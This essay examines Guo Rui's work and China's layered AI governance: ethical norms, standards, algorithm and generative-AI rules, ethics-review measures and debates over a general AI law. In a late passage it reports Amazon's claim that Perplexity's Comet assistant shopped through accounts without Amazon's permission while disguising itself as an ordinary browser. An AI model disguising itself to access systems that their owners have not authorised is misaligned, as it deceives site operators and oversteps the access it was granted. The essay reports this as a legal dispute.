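# Guo Rui on regulating AI in China: ethics, standards and law

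## Guo Rui's work and the kinds of rule that govern AI in China

Guo Rui (郭锐) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on company law, disability rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He earned two law degrees at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, then a master's and a doctorate at Harvard Law School. As a law professor at Renmin University of China, he taught corporate law and AI ethics and led a disability law clinic. According to *Rui Guo*, a profile from Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, his research dealt with how state power influences Chinese companies and what corporate social responsibility means under those conditions.

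He did his official work on AI through standards bodies. An earlier profile, Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, lists him as a member of the AI subcommittee of the national committee for information technology standards. It also lists him as lead expert of the AI ethics research group in a working group of the Standardization Administration of China, the agency that issues national standards. He helped draft the country's first white paper on AI standardization (2018) and led the drafting of a report on AI's ethical risks (2019). In 2024–25 he was a visiting scholar at Harvard, where he researched law, AI, corporations and human rights.

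White papers and research reports are not binding. Neither is much of what Chinese bodies have since published on AI, but breaching some of the other documents can lead to fines. The titles are little help in telling them apart, because "norms", "provisions", "measures" and "guidelines" sound much alike in translation. The reader needs to know who issued the text, whom it covers and what a regulator can do about a breach.

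### Ethical norms

Ethical norms are published statements of how people who develop, supply, use or manage AI should behave. They carry no penalties of their own. Government committees, industry associations and companies can all issue them. The best-known Chinese set is the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a state committee of AI governance specialists published on 25 September 2021.

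The six basic norms are to advance human welfare, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Another 18 requirements apply these norms to managing, researching and developing, supplying, and using AI. "Management" includes writing regulations and technical standards, and "use" includes buying and operating a product, so the norms apply to officials and ordinary customers as well as to developers.

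Some of the norms' wording is specific enough to guide product design. People should be able to refuse an AI service, withdraw from an interaction at any time and shut the system down. Suppliers should respect and help vulnerable groups and offer them alternatives where necessary. But the norms don't specify who enforces them or how violations are punished, as the translators note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that doesn't let users withdraw violates the norms but faces no penalty unless a binding rule imposes the same duty.

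### Technical standards

A technical standard is a specification issued by a standards body, usually voluntary unless a law or regulator requires it. In China, a national standard's number begins with GB if the standard is mandatory and GB/T if it is recommended. Recommended standards are not legally enforceable, but regulators widely consult them when judging whether a company has met its legal duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), an overview written for lawyers. A firm that departs from a recommended standard therefore probably has more to explain if regulators inspect it.

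The labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest example of the mandatory kind. Since 1 September 2025, government measures have required labels that users can see and hidden identifiers in file metadata, which distribution platforms must check. The standard GB 45438-2025 sets the technical details and is part of the binding rules, although engineers will read it like any other specification.

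The Standardization Administration issued 27 national standards on AI in 2025 alone. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 "key standards" for AI, according to Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry and information technology, in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

Lawyers call both ethical norms and voluntary standards soft law, meaning rules that are intended to guide conduct but that no court or agency can directly enforce.

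### Departmental rules

Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which are binding but rank below statutes passed by the legislature. Most of China's AI-specific regulation consists of such rules. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), classes as departmental rules those on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) and generative AI.

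The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them. They bind companies that use algorithms to rank, filter, recommend or generate online information in mainland China, or to dispatch work. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the full text in English. Providers must tell users that the service uses an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles. They must let users switch off personalised recommendation, and may not build models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. A service able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of its algorithm, including a self-assessment, with the regulator within ten working days of launch.

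The penalties depend on which duty a company breaks. A company that breaks the duties on disclosure, the off switch or filing first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The fine is small for a large platform, so the suspension is probably the greater threat. The articles that protect minors, older people, delivery workers and consumers facing unfair price differences set no fine of their own, so regulators have to rely on penalties in other laws. The final text also omits the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

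The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures specifically for generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They do not cover a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there.

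Providers must train on data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information unless the law allows another basis. They must take effective steps to prevent discrimination, from the choice of training data through to the running service. They must also keep the output free of content that Chinese law prohibits, including incitement to subvert state power. If they find unlawful content, they must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require providers to disclose the source, size and types of their training data and the rules used to label it. Services that can shape public opinion must go through a security assessment and the same filing system as recommendation algorithms.

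These measures set no fine. Regulators punish breaches under existing statutes on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those statutes don't cover a breach, regulators can warn, criticise publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The regulator uses these powers. Legal 500 describes a nationwide campaign from April 2026 against unlawful AI applications, whose targets include missing filings and missing labels.

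### Statutes

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passes statutes, as does its Standing Committee, which meets between the annual sessions. Statutes bind companies, individuals and public bodies, and a breach can lead to administrative penalties, a civil suit or, for some acts, prosecution. No national statute deals with AI alone, but the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law apply to AI systems when network security, important data or personal information is involved.

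The Beijing Internet Court held that the facial information in face-swapping apps is personal information under the Personal Information Protection Law. It also found that an AI companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission.

In 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and safety supervision. It gives companies no detailed duties, so it serves mainly as a basis for later rules.

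### How ethics gained a procedure

Binding rules already covered ethics before that. The 2022 algorithm provisions require providers to set up a system for ethics review, among other systems, and regulators can fine a provider that neglects it. But the provisions don't specify who carries out the review, what the reviewers examine or how long they may take.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies have issued trial measures on AI ethics review that now fill in most of that. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial translation, gives the date of issue as 3 April 2026, while Legal 500 lists them as in effect from March. The measures build on general measures for ethics review in science and technology from 2023. Unlike the generative AI rules, they cover research and development that may pose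 risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development.

Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI work must set up an ethics committee with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The person in charge of a project applies to the committee with an ethical risk assessment, an emergency plan and a project plan that covers the algorithms, data sources and intended users. Under the ordinary procedure, at least five members meet to weigh the project's benefits against its risks and check for bias in the training data and the design. They also check whether users can intervene in the system, whether its workings and risks are reasonably disclosed, whether logs would let someone trace a fault, and whether private data is safe. The committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project,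 require changes or refuse it. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal. The committee generally reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

An organisation without a suitable committee can turn to an outside service centre. Xin said in August that several cities were being organised to carry out these reviews and services.

Three kinds of project need a further check by outside experts: systems joining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications able to sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The experts have 30 days, and follow-up reviews take place about every six months. The expert check may be waived if a project already needs filing or approval under the rules for algorithms, deep synthesis or generative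 AI, and that process includes ethical requirements. This exception could cover many public chatbots, and the quality of their outside scrutiny would then depend on the filing process.

The duties in the 2026 measures are compulsory, but the only penalties are those available under the cybersecurity, data, personal information and science statutes and other existing rules. Where no statute applies, the 2022 and 2023 rules let regulators at least issue a warning and order a correction. The 2026 measures have no such provision, so although a company that never sets up a committee has clearly broken them, it is not obvious what penalty a regulator could impose for that alone. Geopolitechs' commentary describes a duty to submit proof of ethics review with an algorithm filing, but none of the 37 translated articles contains that duty.

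The Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, released on 19 May 2026, come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. This is a separate body from the information technology committee on whose AI subcommittee Guo sat. The drafters included Tsinghua University and three of the companies that the guidelines cover, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. Although the guidelines come from a standards body, they are soft law, because they are officially described as a "principle-based and reference technical document" (Jiang and Shi, 2026, *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*).

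Their content is close to that of the 2021 norms, but they add newer concerns. Developers and providers should build in human control and emergency intervention at key stages, and people should keep the power to judge and correct in important processes. Users should avoid relying on AI for emotional support or letting it replace human company.

### Where the AI law stands

China still has no general statute on AI. The legislature put the subject in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but as of August 2026 no official draft had appeared, according to Legal 500. The complete drafts in circulation are scholars' proposals without legal effect.

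China's legislative work on AI is at an early stage. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and none of them is an AI law. The plan places legislation on the "healthy development" of AI among its preparatory projects. The responsible bodies are to research and draft these, and the legislature will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

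The government has spoken more urgently. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its own 2026 plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the legislative process for an AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the same agency, repeated the promise on 3 November, this time for "basic" and comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

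None of this had produced a bill by early November. The only item on AI in the agenda proposed for the Standing Committee's session of 2–6 November is an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026).

Zhi says China is regulating particular uses first and will pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. He defends this gradual approach because industries differ so much that an early general law could end up as empty principles. He still wants the duties on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move eventually from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority. Wang's announcement also included a promise of safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which suggests that a statute would sit alongside soft law.

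## Ethical principles, standards and risk management inside companies

Between 2018 and 2020 Guo went from writing ethical principles for AI to asking how companies could act on them. The principles appeared in the AI Standardization White Paper of January 2018. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, compiled the white paper. More than 30 academic and industry organisations contributed.

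Guo's Chinese biography, which appeared on the civil and commercial law website 民商法律网 in a 2020 notice of his book, says he wrote the white paper's part on safety, privacy and ethics. The English version says only that he took part in drafting the white paper, so others may have contributed to the wording.

### The 2018 white paper

The ethics section starts from the need for public confidence that AI's benefits far outweigh its harms. The drafters doubted that traditional controls could provide that confidence, because AI, unlike nuclear technology, does not depend on large installations. Anyone with the right skills can make an AI product, and its spread is hard to trace. A running system also makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may not foresee the consequences. The drafters therefore wanted ethical requirements to apply from the design stage, with goals that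 match "the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). They looked to broad public consensus to define those morals, which offers little to a minority that disagrees.

The principle of human interests makes human welfare the ultimate goal of AI. It calls for respect for human rights, public education about AI's risks, and vigilance against biased decisions. The drafters give the example of a university that trains an algorithm on its past admissions. If earlier staff discriminated by sex, the algorithm may worsen the bias with each round of calculation, and the bias will persist in society unless someone corrects it.

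The principle of liability holds that developers should be accountable for AI technology and that there should be a reasonable system of liability and compensation for its use. This requires developers to be transparent about how and why a system reached a particular decision, because otherwise it is hard to work out who is at fault. They should also be transparent about the sources of the data and the hazards that arise when several AI systems work together.

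For companies that use AI commercially, liability entails "consistency of rights and responsibilities". Companies should keep proper records of necessary business data and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their applications. In return, they may protect their core parameters as intellectual property or trade secrets. This protection can conflict with those duties. If fault depends on knowing why a system made a decision, a company that withholds its core parameters may also be withholding the evidence. The drafters acknowledged that secrecy and transparency were out of balance in the industry, but they didn't propose a boundary between them.

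The part on privacy is more concrete. An algorithm can infer private facts from public data, or use one person's online behaviour to learn about friends and relatives. Consent to the original collection doesn't cover such inferences, so the drafters wanted rules that govern the collection and use of data whatever the user has agreed to. They also suggested "algorithmic agents", software that would grant or refuse access to a person's data depending on the situation. They warned that government departments and officials could misuse personal data, which is notable because the document came from a ministry's own think tank.

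The drafters put all this in a document about standards because China had few laws or standards on AI at the time, and the white paper was a plan for filling that gap. Standards can also turn a general duty into a requirement that a laboratory can test. The drafters expected conformity testing to improve products such as facial recognition systems and service robots, and they wanted safety standards to protect users' privacy and keep AI systems in line with human ethics. Their industrial aims were to bring research to market faster, stop large firms from locking in their users, and make Chinese products more competitive abroad.

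Putting ethics in such a document probably exposed it to engineers who would not have read a philosophical essay. But the ethics section sets no thresholds or measurements for testing whether a product follows the principles. Shen Kui (2024), a law professor at Peking University, calls the white paper's principles relatively rough and brief in *论软法的实施机制*, a study of how soft law takes effect.

### From principles to risk management

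The white paper's drafters thought the industry did so little about ethics because engineers and design teams tended to ignore ethical issues during development, and because companies weren't used to a workflow that considered everyone with a stake in the product. Wording the principles better would do little to solve either problem.

Guo led the drafting of a report on AI's ethical risks that came out in May 2019. MERICS (2021), a China research institute in Berlin, includes it in a timeline of the main Chinese documents on AI ethics and governance.

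Guo set out his own position in *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战*, an April 2019 article that the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants republished. He gave two principles for AI, fundamental human interests and responsibility. Machines could not yet make ethical decisions, he said, but their decisions had ethical consequences. Law normally addresses people and organisations, who can follow its principles. Guo nevertheless thought ethical principles should apply to AI systems, because they simulate and extend human intelligence.

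Guo recommended defining the rights and duties of developers, of producers or service providers, and of users, so that self-driving cars and drones could come into use safely. His advice suggests what it could mean to apply a principle to a machine that can't make ethical decisions. On this reading, the principle sets the standard for the system's behavior, while people and companies carry the duties. In the same article, Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, said that assigning those duties is difficult because so many parties contribute to an AI system that there may be no single one to hold responsible after an accident. Tian proposed designating a representative to whom liability could attach.

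Guo's book 人工智能的伦理和治理 (The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence) followed in August 2020. Its premise is that AI differs in kind from earlier tools because it takes part in human decisions, either because the technology has a degree of autonomy or because society gives it a role in deciding. The admissions algorithm fits both descriptions, since it finds its own patterns in the data and the university relies on its scores. Autonomy is the stronger argument for a difference in kind, because a social role in decisions is not new. Banks and officials relied on simple scoring formulas long before modern AI. But the social role does explain why the same software can be harmless in one setting and troubling in another.

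Most of the book covers particular uses of AI: targeted marketing, news recommendation, financial risk control, self-driving cars, sex robots, policing and the courts. The introduction criticises "moral algorithms", a term for attempts to build ethical judgment into machines. Guo said in 2019 that machines can't yet make ethical decisions, which is one reason to doubt such attempts.

Guo's last chapter covers ethical risk management, which means identifying, rating and reducing the ethical harms an AI system may cause. He treats this as a continuing task for the organisation responsible for the system, and discusses indicators of risk, good practice and ethics committees in companies. In the admissions case, risk management would mean checking the past data for discrimination before training and estimating how many applicants a biased score could affect. The university or its supplier would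 then correct the data or limit the algorithm's role, and test the results again after each admissions round. A principle of fairness sets the goal but doesn't make anyone responsible for these checks, so a procedure is needed to assign them.

*人工智能的伦理风险及其治理*, an article in Beihang University's social science journal, also concludes that ongoing risk management is the better way to govern AI. It divides the risks into those from algorithms, data and applications, which matters in practice because different people in a company control each.

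Guo's chapter on recommendation systems uses Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, as its example and covers the ethical risks of recommending content and the effect of algorithms on social diversity. Shen describes how such a risk arises on YouTube, where the algorithm aimed to maximise viewing time and, in predicting what people would like, also determined what they saw. The resulting feedback loop helped to spread sensational false videos and conspiracy theories. Because this can happen without any engineer intending it, a check at launch could easily miss it, and the company has to keep measuring what the system promotes. China's 2022 algorithm rules later gave individual users a remedy as well, by letting them turn recommendations off.

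Another argument for putting ethics committees inside companies is that existing committees leave a gap. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the 2021 MERICS report that contains the timeline, names Guo as an advocate of company ethics committees and describes the problem in medicine. Technology firms developed most of the AI that hospitals used, but the health sector's ethics committees had no authority over those firms. In several provinces and cities, the committees also lacked expertise in AI. A committee at the developer would at least see the system while its design could still be changed.

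### Why companies ignore ethical norms

Shen's study is a hard test for this approach because it starts from evidence that ethical norms have very little effect. Shen calls this an "effectiveness deficit", meaning that institutions work hard at writing norms but get little compliance. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, had collected more than 160 sets of AI guidelines by 2020, and only ten of them had any enforcement mechanism.

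Shen also cites an experiment at North Carolina State University with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers told one group to use the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and did not show it to the other. Each participant answered eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions at work. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, among either students or professionals. The experiment is good evidence against relying on engineers to read a code, but weaker evidence against committees, because no participant had to defend a decision to a reviewer. It also did not test Chinese companies.

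Several of Shen's seven reasons for the deficit concern the norms themselves. No one can enforce them. They are also so abstract that an engineer can't tell what to change, and hardly any go into technical detail. Governments, companies, industry associations and research institutes have issued too many of them, often using the same word for different things. Even "transparency", one of the most common principles, varies in what it requires and where it applies.

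Other reasons are commercial. AI is so profitable that ethical concerns rarely outweigh the gains, and a company that stops to deal with them may lose to a faster competitor. Compliance can also be paradoxical, because techniques that protect privacy may need large amounts of data, which companies have sometimes gathered by invading privacy. Shen thinks it likely that developers often break the norms first and consider compliance later.

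The last two reasons are broader. Drawing on sociologists, Shen argues that industry, business and science each pursue their own goals and that ethics has little influence on them from outside. Ulrich Beck, the German theorist of risk, compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. Shen also blames the fatalism of most guidelines, which present the advance of AI as inevitable and adapting to it as society's only option. These claims are hard to test, and in their strongest form they would rule out the remedies Shen goes on to propose.

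Shen thinks there is some effect. Google has published yearly accounts of how it applies its AI principles, although no neutral body has fully assessed them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues had more practical success with "datasheets", standard forms that describe a training dataset's contents, purpose and method of collection. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying them internally. This is encouraging for Guo's approach, since a specific form that an engineer must fill in did better than a general statement of values.

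### What could make the norms work

Shen thinks soft law is still worth having because it can be revised quickly, fitted to particular technologies and applied across borders. But companies need reasons to comply beyond agreement with its values. Shen proposes six kinds of support: dedicated organisations, pressure, incentives, technical methods, specific benchmarks and links with binding law.

Guo's proposals are strongest on organisation. An ethics committee gives someone the permanent job of monitoring projects. Shen lists such bodies among the ways to supervise compliance but doubts their independence. According to Shen, Google dismissed Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in 2020 over a paper that criticised large language models, and several senior colleagues left afterwards. Shen therefore puts more trust in outside watchdogs and in research teams set up to build ethics into products.

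Guo's attention to particular uses also helps make ethical principles less abstract. Shen wants separate benchmarks for different products, noting that a care robot that helps people bathe raises different concerns from one that helps them walk. Guo's book is organised by application, which is a start on such benchmarks, though a benchmark also needs a pass criterion that engineers can apply. Shen recommends technical methods such as the datasheets and ECCOLA, a Finnish method that brings ethical questions into each short cycle of software development. The white paper's drafters asked for practical procedures that designers could use to protect privacy, but did not write them.

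The approach offers least on market pressure. Shen suggests that independent bodies certify or rate companies, that governments buy only AI that meets ethical norms, and that regulators go easier on firms with a good record. The white paper's support for conformity testing could lead to certification, but apart from public trust, its ethics section offers companies little reward for behaving well. It also doesn't provide for pressure from staff and customers. Shen's examples of such pressure are American. In 2019, thousands of Google employees protested against the membership of a new AI ethics council, and the company dissolved it little more than a week after setting it up. Shen points out that bad publicity works only if the media are free to criticise and customers care and can choose another product.

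The two scholars hold similar views on law. Legislators can turn a successful norm into a binding rule, and regulators can use existing law against a company that breaks its own promises. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission in the United States can treat a broken ethical commitment as a deceptive business practice. In his section of the white paper, Guo had already left it to the law to define liability and the limits of commercial secrecy. Without those legal rules, an ethics committee could identify a risk and the company could still decide that ignoring it was cheaper. The 2026 measures on ethics review have since made such committees compulsory.

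### The incentives of Chinese companies

Three years before Shen's study, MERICS had found a similar gap between principle and practice in China. Baidu, Tencent and the facial recognition company Megvii had all published ethical principles, but few companies had procedures for carrying them out. Megvii was one of the exceptions, with an ethics committee that was supposed to investigate problems, receive reports from whistleblowers and advise the board. But one foreign expert the company listed as a member denied having joined, and MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

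Public pressure sometimes worked. When the face-swapping app ZAO came out in August 2019, users objected almost at once to how it handled their data. Regulators demanded corrections, WeChat restricted some access to it, and the authorities soon issued rules requiring labels on such content. This supports Shen's claim that bad publicity can change how companies behave, even with China's limits on public debate. But the complaints owed much of their effect to the regulators' response.

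MERICS's more serious criticism was that Chinese AI companies depended on government support and often sold to the police, which gave them political and financial reasons to build what the security services wanted. Its report linked Megvii, Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to the development of software for tracking ethnic minorities. Megvii was therefore associated with one of the most objectionable uses of its technology despite having an ethics committee.

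These findings date from June 2021, before the personal information law was final and before the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, so they are out of date on the duties companies face. The problem of incentives is harder to dismiss, because a committee that reports to a company's management is poorly placed to refuse a state contract. The 2018 white paper acknowledged that officials might misuse personal data, but most of its remedies were aimed at developers and companies. Guo's book covers predictive policing and facial recognition in a chapter on AI in public decisions, where the government itself would often have to manage the risk.

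## Binding rules, a possible AI law and the need for new legal concepts

Binding law, rather than an ethics committee, has to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm and how far the state may use such systems itself. Yet Guo's views on China's binding rules are hard to find. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2021 Ethical Norms or on any proposal for a general AI law. He may have discussed the 2022 algorithm provisions or the 2023 generative AI measures in the Chinese press, but no such comment has been found.

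Guo's fullest recent statement on AI and law is *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, an autumn 2025 interview in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review. He discusses AI agents, companies and courts at length but names no Chinese rule on AI.

His record as a drafter doesn't show what he thinks of rules that other people wrote. For example, his 2020 book covers the ethical risks of Toutiao's recommendations, but that doesn't reveal whether he thinks the off switch in the 2022 provisions is enough.

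### The debate over an AI law

Chinese legal scholars have meanwhile argued over whether the legislature should pass a general AI statute soon or let soft law develop further first.

Advocates of an AI statute have written complete drafts. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences finished a model law in August 2023 and has since revised it. The 2023 version is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). According to Legal 500, the academy's proposal includes a dedicated AI regulator, separate obligations for foundation models (large models on which other companies build products) and licences for high-risk AI activities.

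Scholars from several other institutions put forward a rival draft on 16 March 2024, according to the entry *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The drafting group included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Their *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* specifies situations in which developers, providers and users would be liable for the misuse of AI tools. It would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect intellectual property in content that people create with AI's help. It also gives special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for breaches.

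The copyright clause in the 2023 measures requires providers to respect intellectual property but doesn't define when training a model infringes it. Taking away an author's right to sue would require a statute, because a voluntary standard can only recommend practices, such as keeping records of training data.

Support for legislation grew quickly. In 2024, Beihang University's social science journal published *人工智能法*, a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues. The editors wrote in their introduction that most academics now favoured speeding up AI legislation, but still disagreed about the law's goals, structure and detailed rules. The opening contribution argues that the law should give equal weight to safety and development, since the point of developing AI safely is to benefit society. Legislators would still have to decide which aim gives way when a safety check delays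 a useful product.

Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui argued in 2024 for a different order, in which China starts with soft law and then combines it with binding law. They don't oppose legislation but disagree with the drafters about its timing. The right timing depends largely on how much harm an early mistake would do. Soft law is quick to revise, whereas a poor article in a statute may bind courts and companies for years. But until binding law is in place, people harmed by a company that ignores soft law may have no remedy.

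Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends something in between, "moving fast in small steps". The wider implications of many new things become visible only after perhaps ten years. Legislating in small steps would let lawmakers correct themselves as they learn, though companies would have to keep adapting.

In the interview, Guo hoped that young legal scholars would become "co-authors of new legal frameworks", and he described the rule of law as government by publicly knowable and relatively stable rules. Both remarks suggest that he wants more than voluntary norms. But he didn't call for a statute, and a new framework could also come from court decisions or revisions to existing laws. His main argument raises a difficulty for supporters of both an early statute and soft law. If the basic legal concepts no longer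 fit AI, an early statute could fix the wrong ones in place, and soft law that relies on the same concepts would be no better.

### Decisions that people and machines share

Guo began that argument by criticizing work on ethical principles for AI, which he had once done himself. He said the principles apply to law as they do to other fields, but many address only specific issues and miss the bigger picture. For example, a company might check a shopping assistant and find no biased results or leaks of personal data, but still not have considered what happens to shops, customers and courts when millions of people let software do their buying.

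Guo's next point is that people and machines increasingly make decisions together. For example, a user sets a goal, a model chooses the steps, and a platform controls what the model can access. All three contribute to the result, though none of them may have chosen it. Guo said this creates "responsibility gaps", meaning harms for which the usual rules don't clearly hold anyone responsible. It also shifts power, presumably towards the companies that design the agents and run the platforms.

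Guo concluded that lawyers need to update concepts such as agency, accountability and the boundary between individual and collective interests. In law, "agency" is a relationship in which one person acts for another and can bind them, as when an estate agent signs for a client. In philosophy, it is the capacity to act on one's own intentions. An AI agent resembles an estate agent because it acts for someone else, but people disagree about whether it has intentions, and it has no money of its own to pay compensation. Guo didn't separate the two meanings or offer a new definition of either in the interview.

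He drew his examples from his article "A New Theory of Rights and Boundaries Between the Collective and Individual". One is a lawsuit over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Guo called the case "Comet v. Amazon", but Amazon is the plaintiff and sued Perplexity, the company that makes Comet, in November 2025. Comet's assistant can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the assistant did so without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for users who have authorised it.

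The other example is Alpha Arena, which Guo described as a crypto exchange where AI agents trade autonomously. It was in fact a trading contest held on an existing exchange in late 2025. The organiser, a company called Nof1, gave six language models $10,000 each and let them choose the trades.

The two cases raise different legal problems. In the Comet case, it is fairly clear who wanted the purchase and who carried it out, but the parties disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough when the site's owner refuses. In a market full of trading agents, it may be unclear who caused a loss. For example, hundreds of agents with different owners might react to the same signal and sell within seconds of each other. The price would collapse, although no owner ordered the sale or intended the crash, and each agent contributed only slightly to it.

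### Yan Fu and the need for new words

Guo compared the present with the time when Yan Fu, a Chinese translator and thinker, translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is about how much power society may rightly exercise over the individual. His translation appeared in 1903 as 群己权界论, roughly "on the boundary between the rights of the group and the self". According to Guo, Yan Fu had to invent new vocabulary to match a changing reality, and lawyers now face a similar task in a world "where not all actors are human".

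An AI agent is hard to place on either side of Mill's boundary. It acts for one person, so its conduct looks like an exercise of that person's freedom. But a company built it, and the same model acts in much the same way for its other users. Restricting the agent would therefore both limit an individual's choices and regulate a mass activity.

The comparison is weaker as a guide to what lawyers should do. Yan Fu had a finished theory to translate and needed Chinese words for it. Legal scholars have no comparable theory of AI agents to translate, so they would have to develop the ideas along with the words.

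Others are attempting this in Chinese. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, starts from the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, which combines 智 (roughly wisdom) and 能 (roughly ability). The essay traces many of AI's risks to a mismatch between the two, because technical progress tends to separate abilities that used to go together and strengthen each alone. It recommends that legislators match ability and wisdom to the task.

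Like Guo, the essay argues against going through problems one at a time. Its author fears that a law organised around a list of risks, such as discrimination, privacy and job losses, would treat AI as a single thing and overlook how much systems differ in ability and use. The remedy is still very general, and a judge would need a way to measure "wisdom" before using the distinction to decide a case.

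### Would existing law be enough?

A sceptic could reply that the law of agency, contract and negligence has handled new machines before and can handle these. A user who sends software to buy something is responsible for the purchase, and a company that sells defective software is responsible for the defect. Some legislation already covers part of the problem. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, recognises contracts that software agents form with each other, even if no person has reviewed the terms.

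The dispute over Comet fits this view quite well. A court can ask who authorised access to the account and whether Amazon was entitled to refuse it, much as it would if the customer had sent a human assistant. It doesn't have to decide whether the software is a legal actor.

Negligence is harder to apply to autonomous agents. A victim who sues in the United States generally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and an agent that finds its own route to a goal may do something that neither its user nor its developer expected. Even here, some legal scholars propose only a limited reform, in which courts would relax the foreseeability requirement for personal injuries caused by these agents and leave the rules alone where they already favour victims. They argue partly that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, and so should be held responsible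 for the results.

Guo said in the interview that settling one dispute doesn't settle the wider problem. An agent that browses a shopping site could also trade in a financial market or handle customer complaints. A court ruling in *Amazon* v. *Perplexity* will address access to websites, but not market crashes or unfair treatment of customers. If judges and regulators in each field devise their own answer, the same software could count as a tool in one case and as something closer to a representative in another.

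This is a good reason to coordinate different fields of law. It is less clearly a reason for new concepts, because legislators could coordinate the fields using existing ones, for instance by making the person or company that deploys an agent liable wherever the agent acts. The case of many trading agents supports Guo better. Each owner may have behaved reasonably, and then nobody would be liable under a rule that requires one person to be at fault. Even in that case, lawmakers could use familiar devices such as compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

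Company law, Guo's own field, has a precedent that supports his argument. Legislators allowed companies to own property, make contracts and be sued in their own name, although a company has no mind or body. They did so because it was useful, and they added directors' duties and accounting rules to control the results. This suggests that law can create a new kind of actor without first settling what that actor is. But people can also use a separate legal entity to shield themselves from liability, and the owner of a badly behaved AI agent would be tempted to do the same.

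### The Delta framework and human flourishing

Guo pointed to "the Delta framework and the idea of human flourishing" for the bigger picture that single-issue principles lack. He discusses both in his article but didn't explain them in the interview. He probably meant the framework in the University of Notre Dame's *DELTA*, which the philosopher Meghan Sullivan created and launched in September 2025, around the time of the interview. The name is the same, and the launch took place at a summit on AI, faith and human flourishing.

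DELTA stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. According to the University of Notre Dame's *2025 Summit on AI, Faith, and Human Flourishing*, Sullivan calls the usual concerns of AI ethics (safety, transparency and privacy) an "ethical floor". She thinks they are important but wants people to also ask whether a technology helps human beings live well. Her view is close to Guo's complaint about principles that deal with specific issues.

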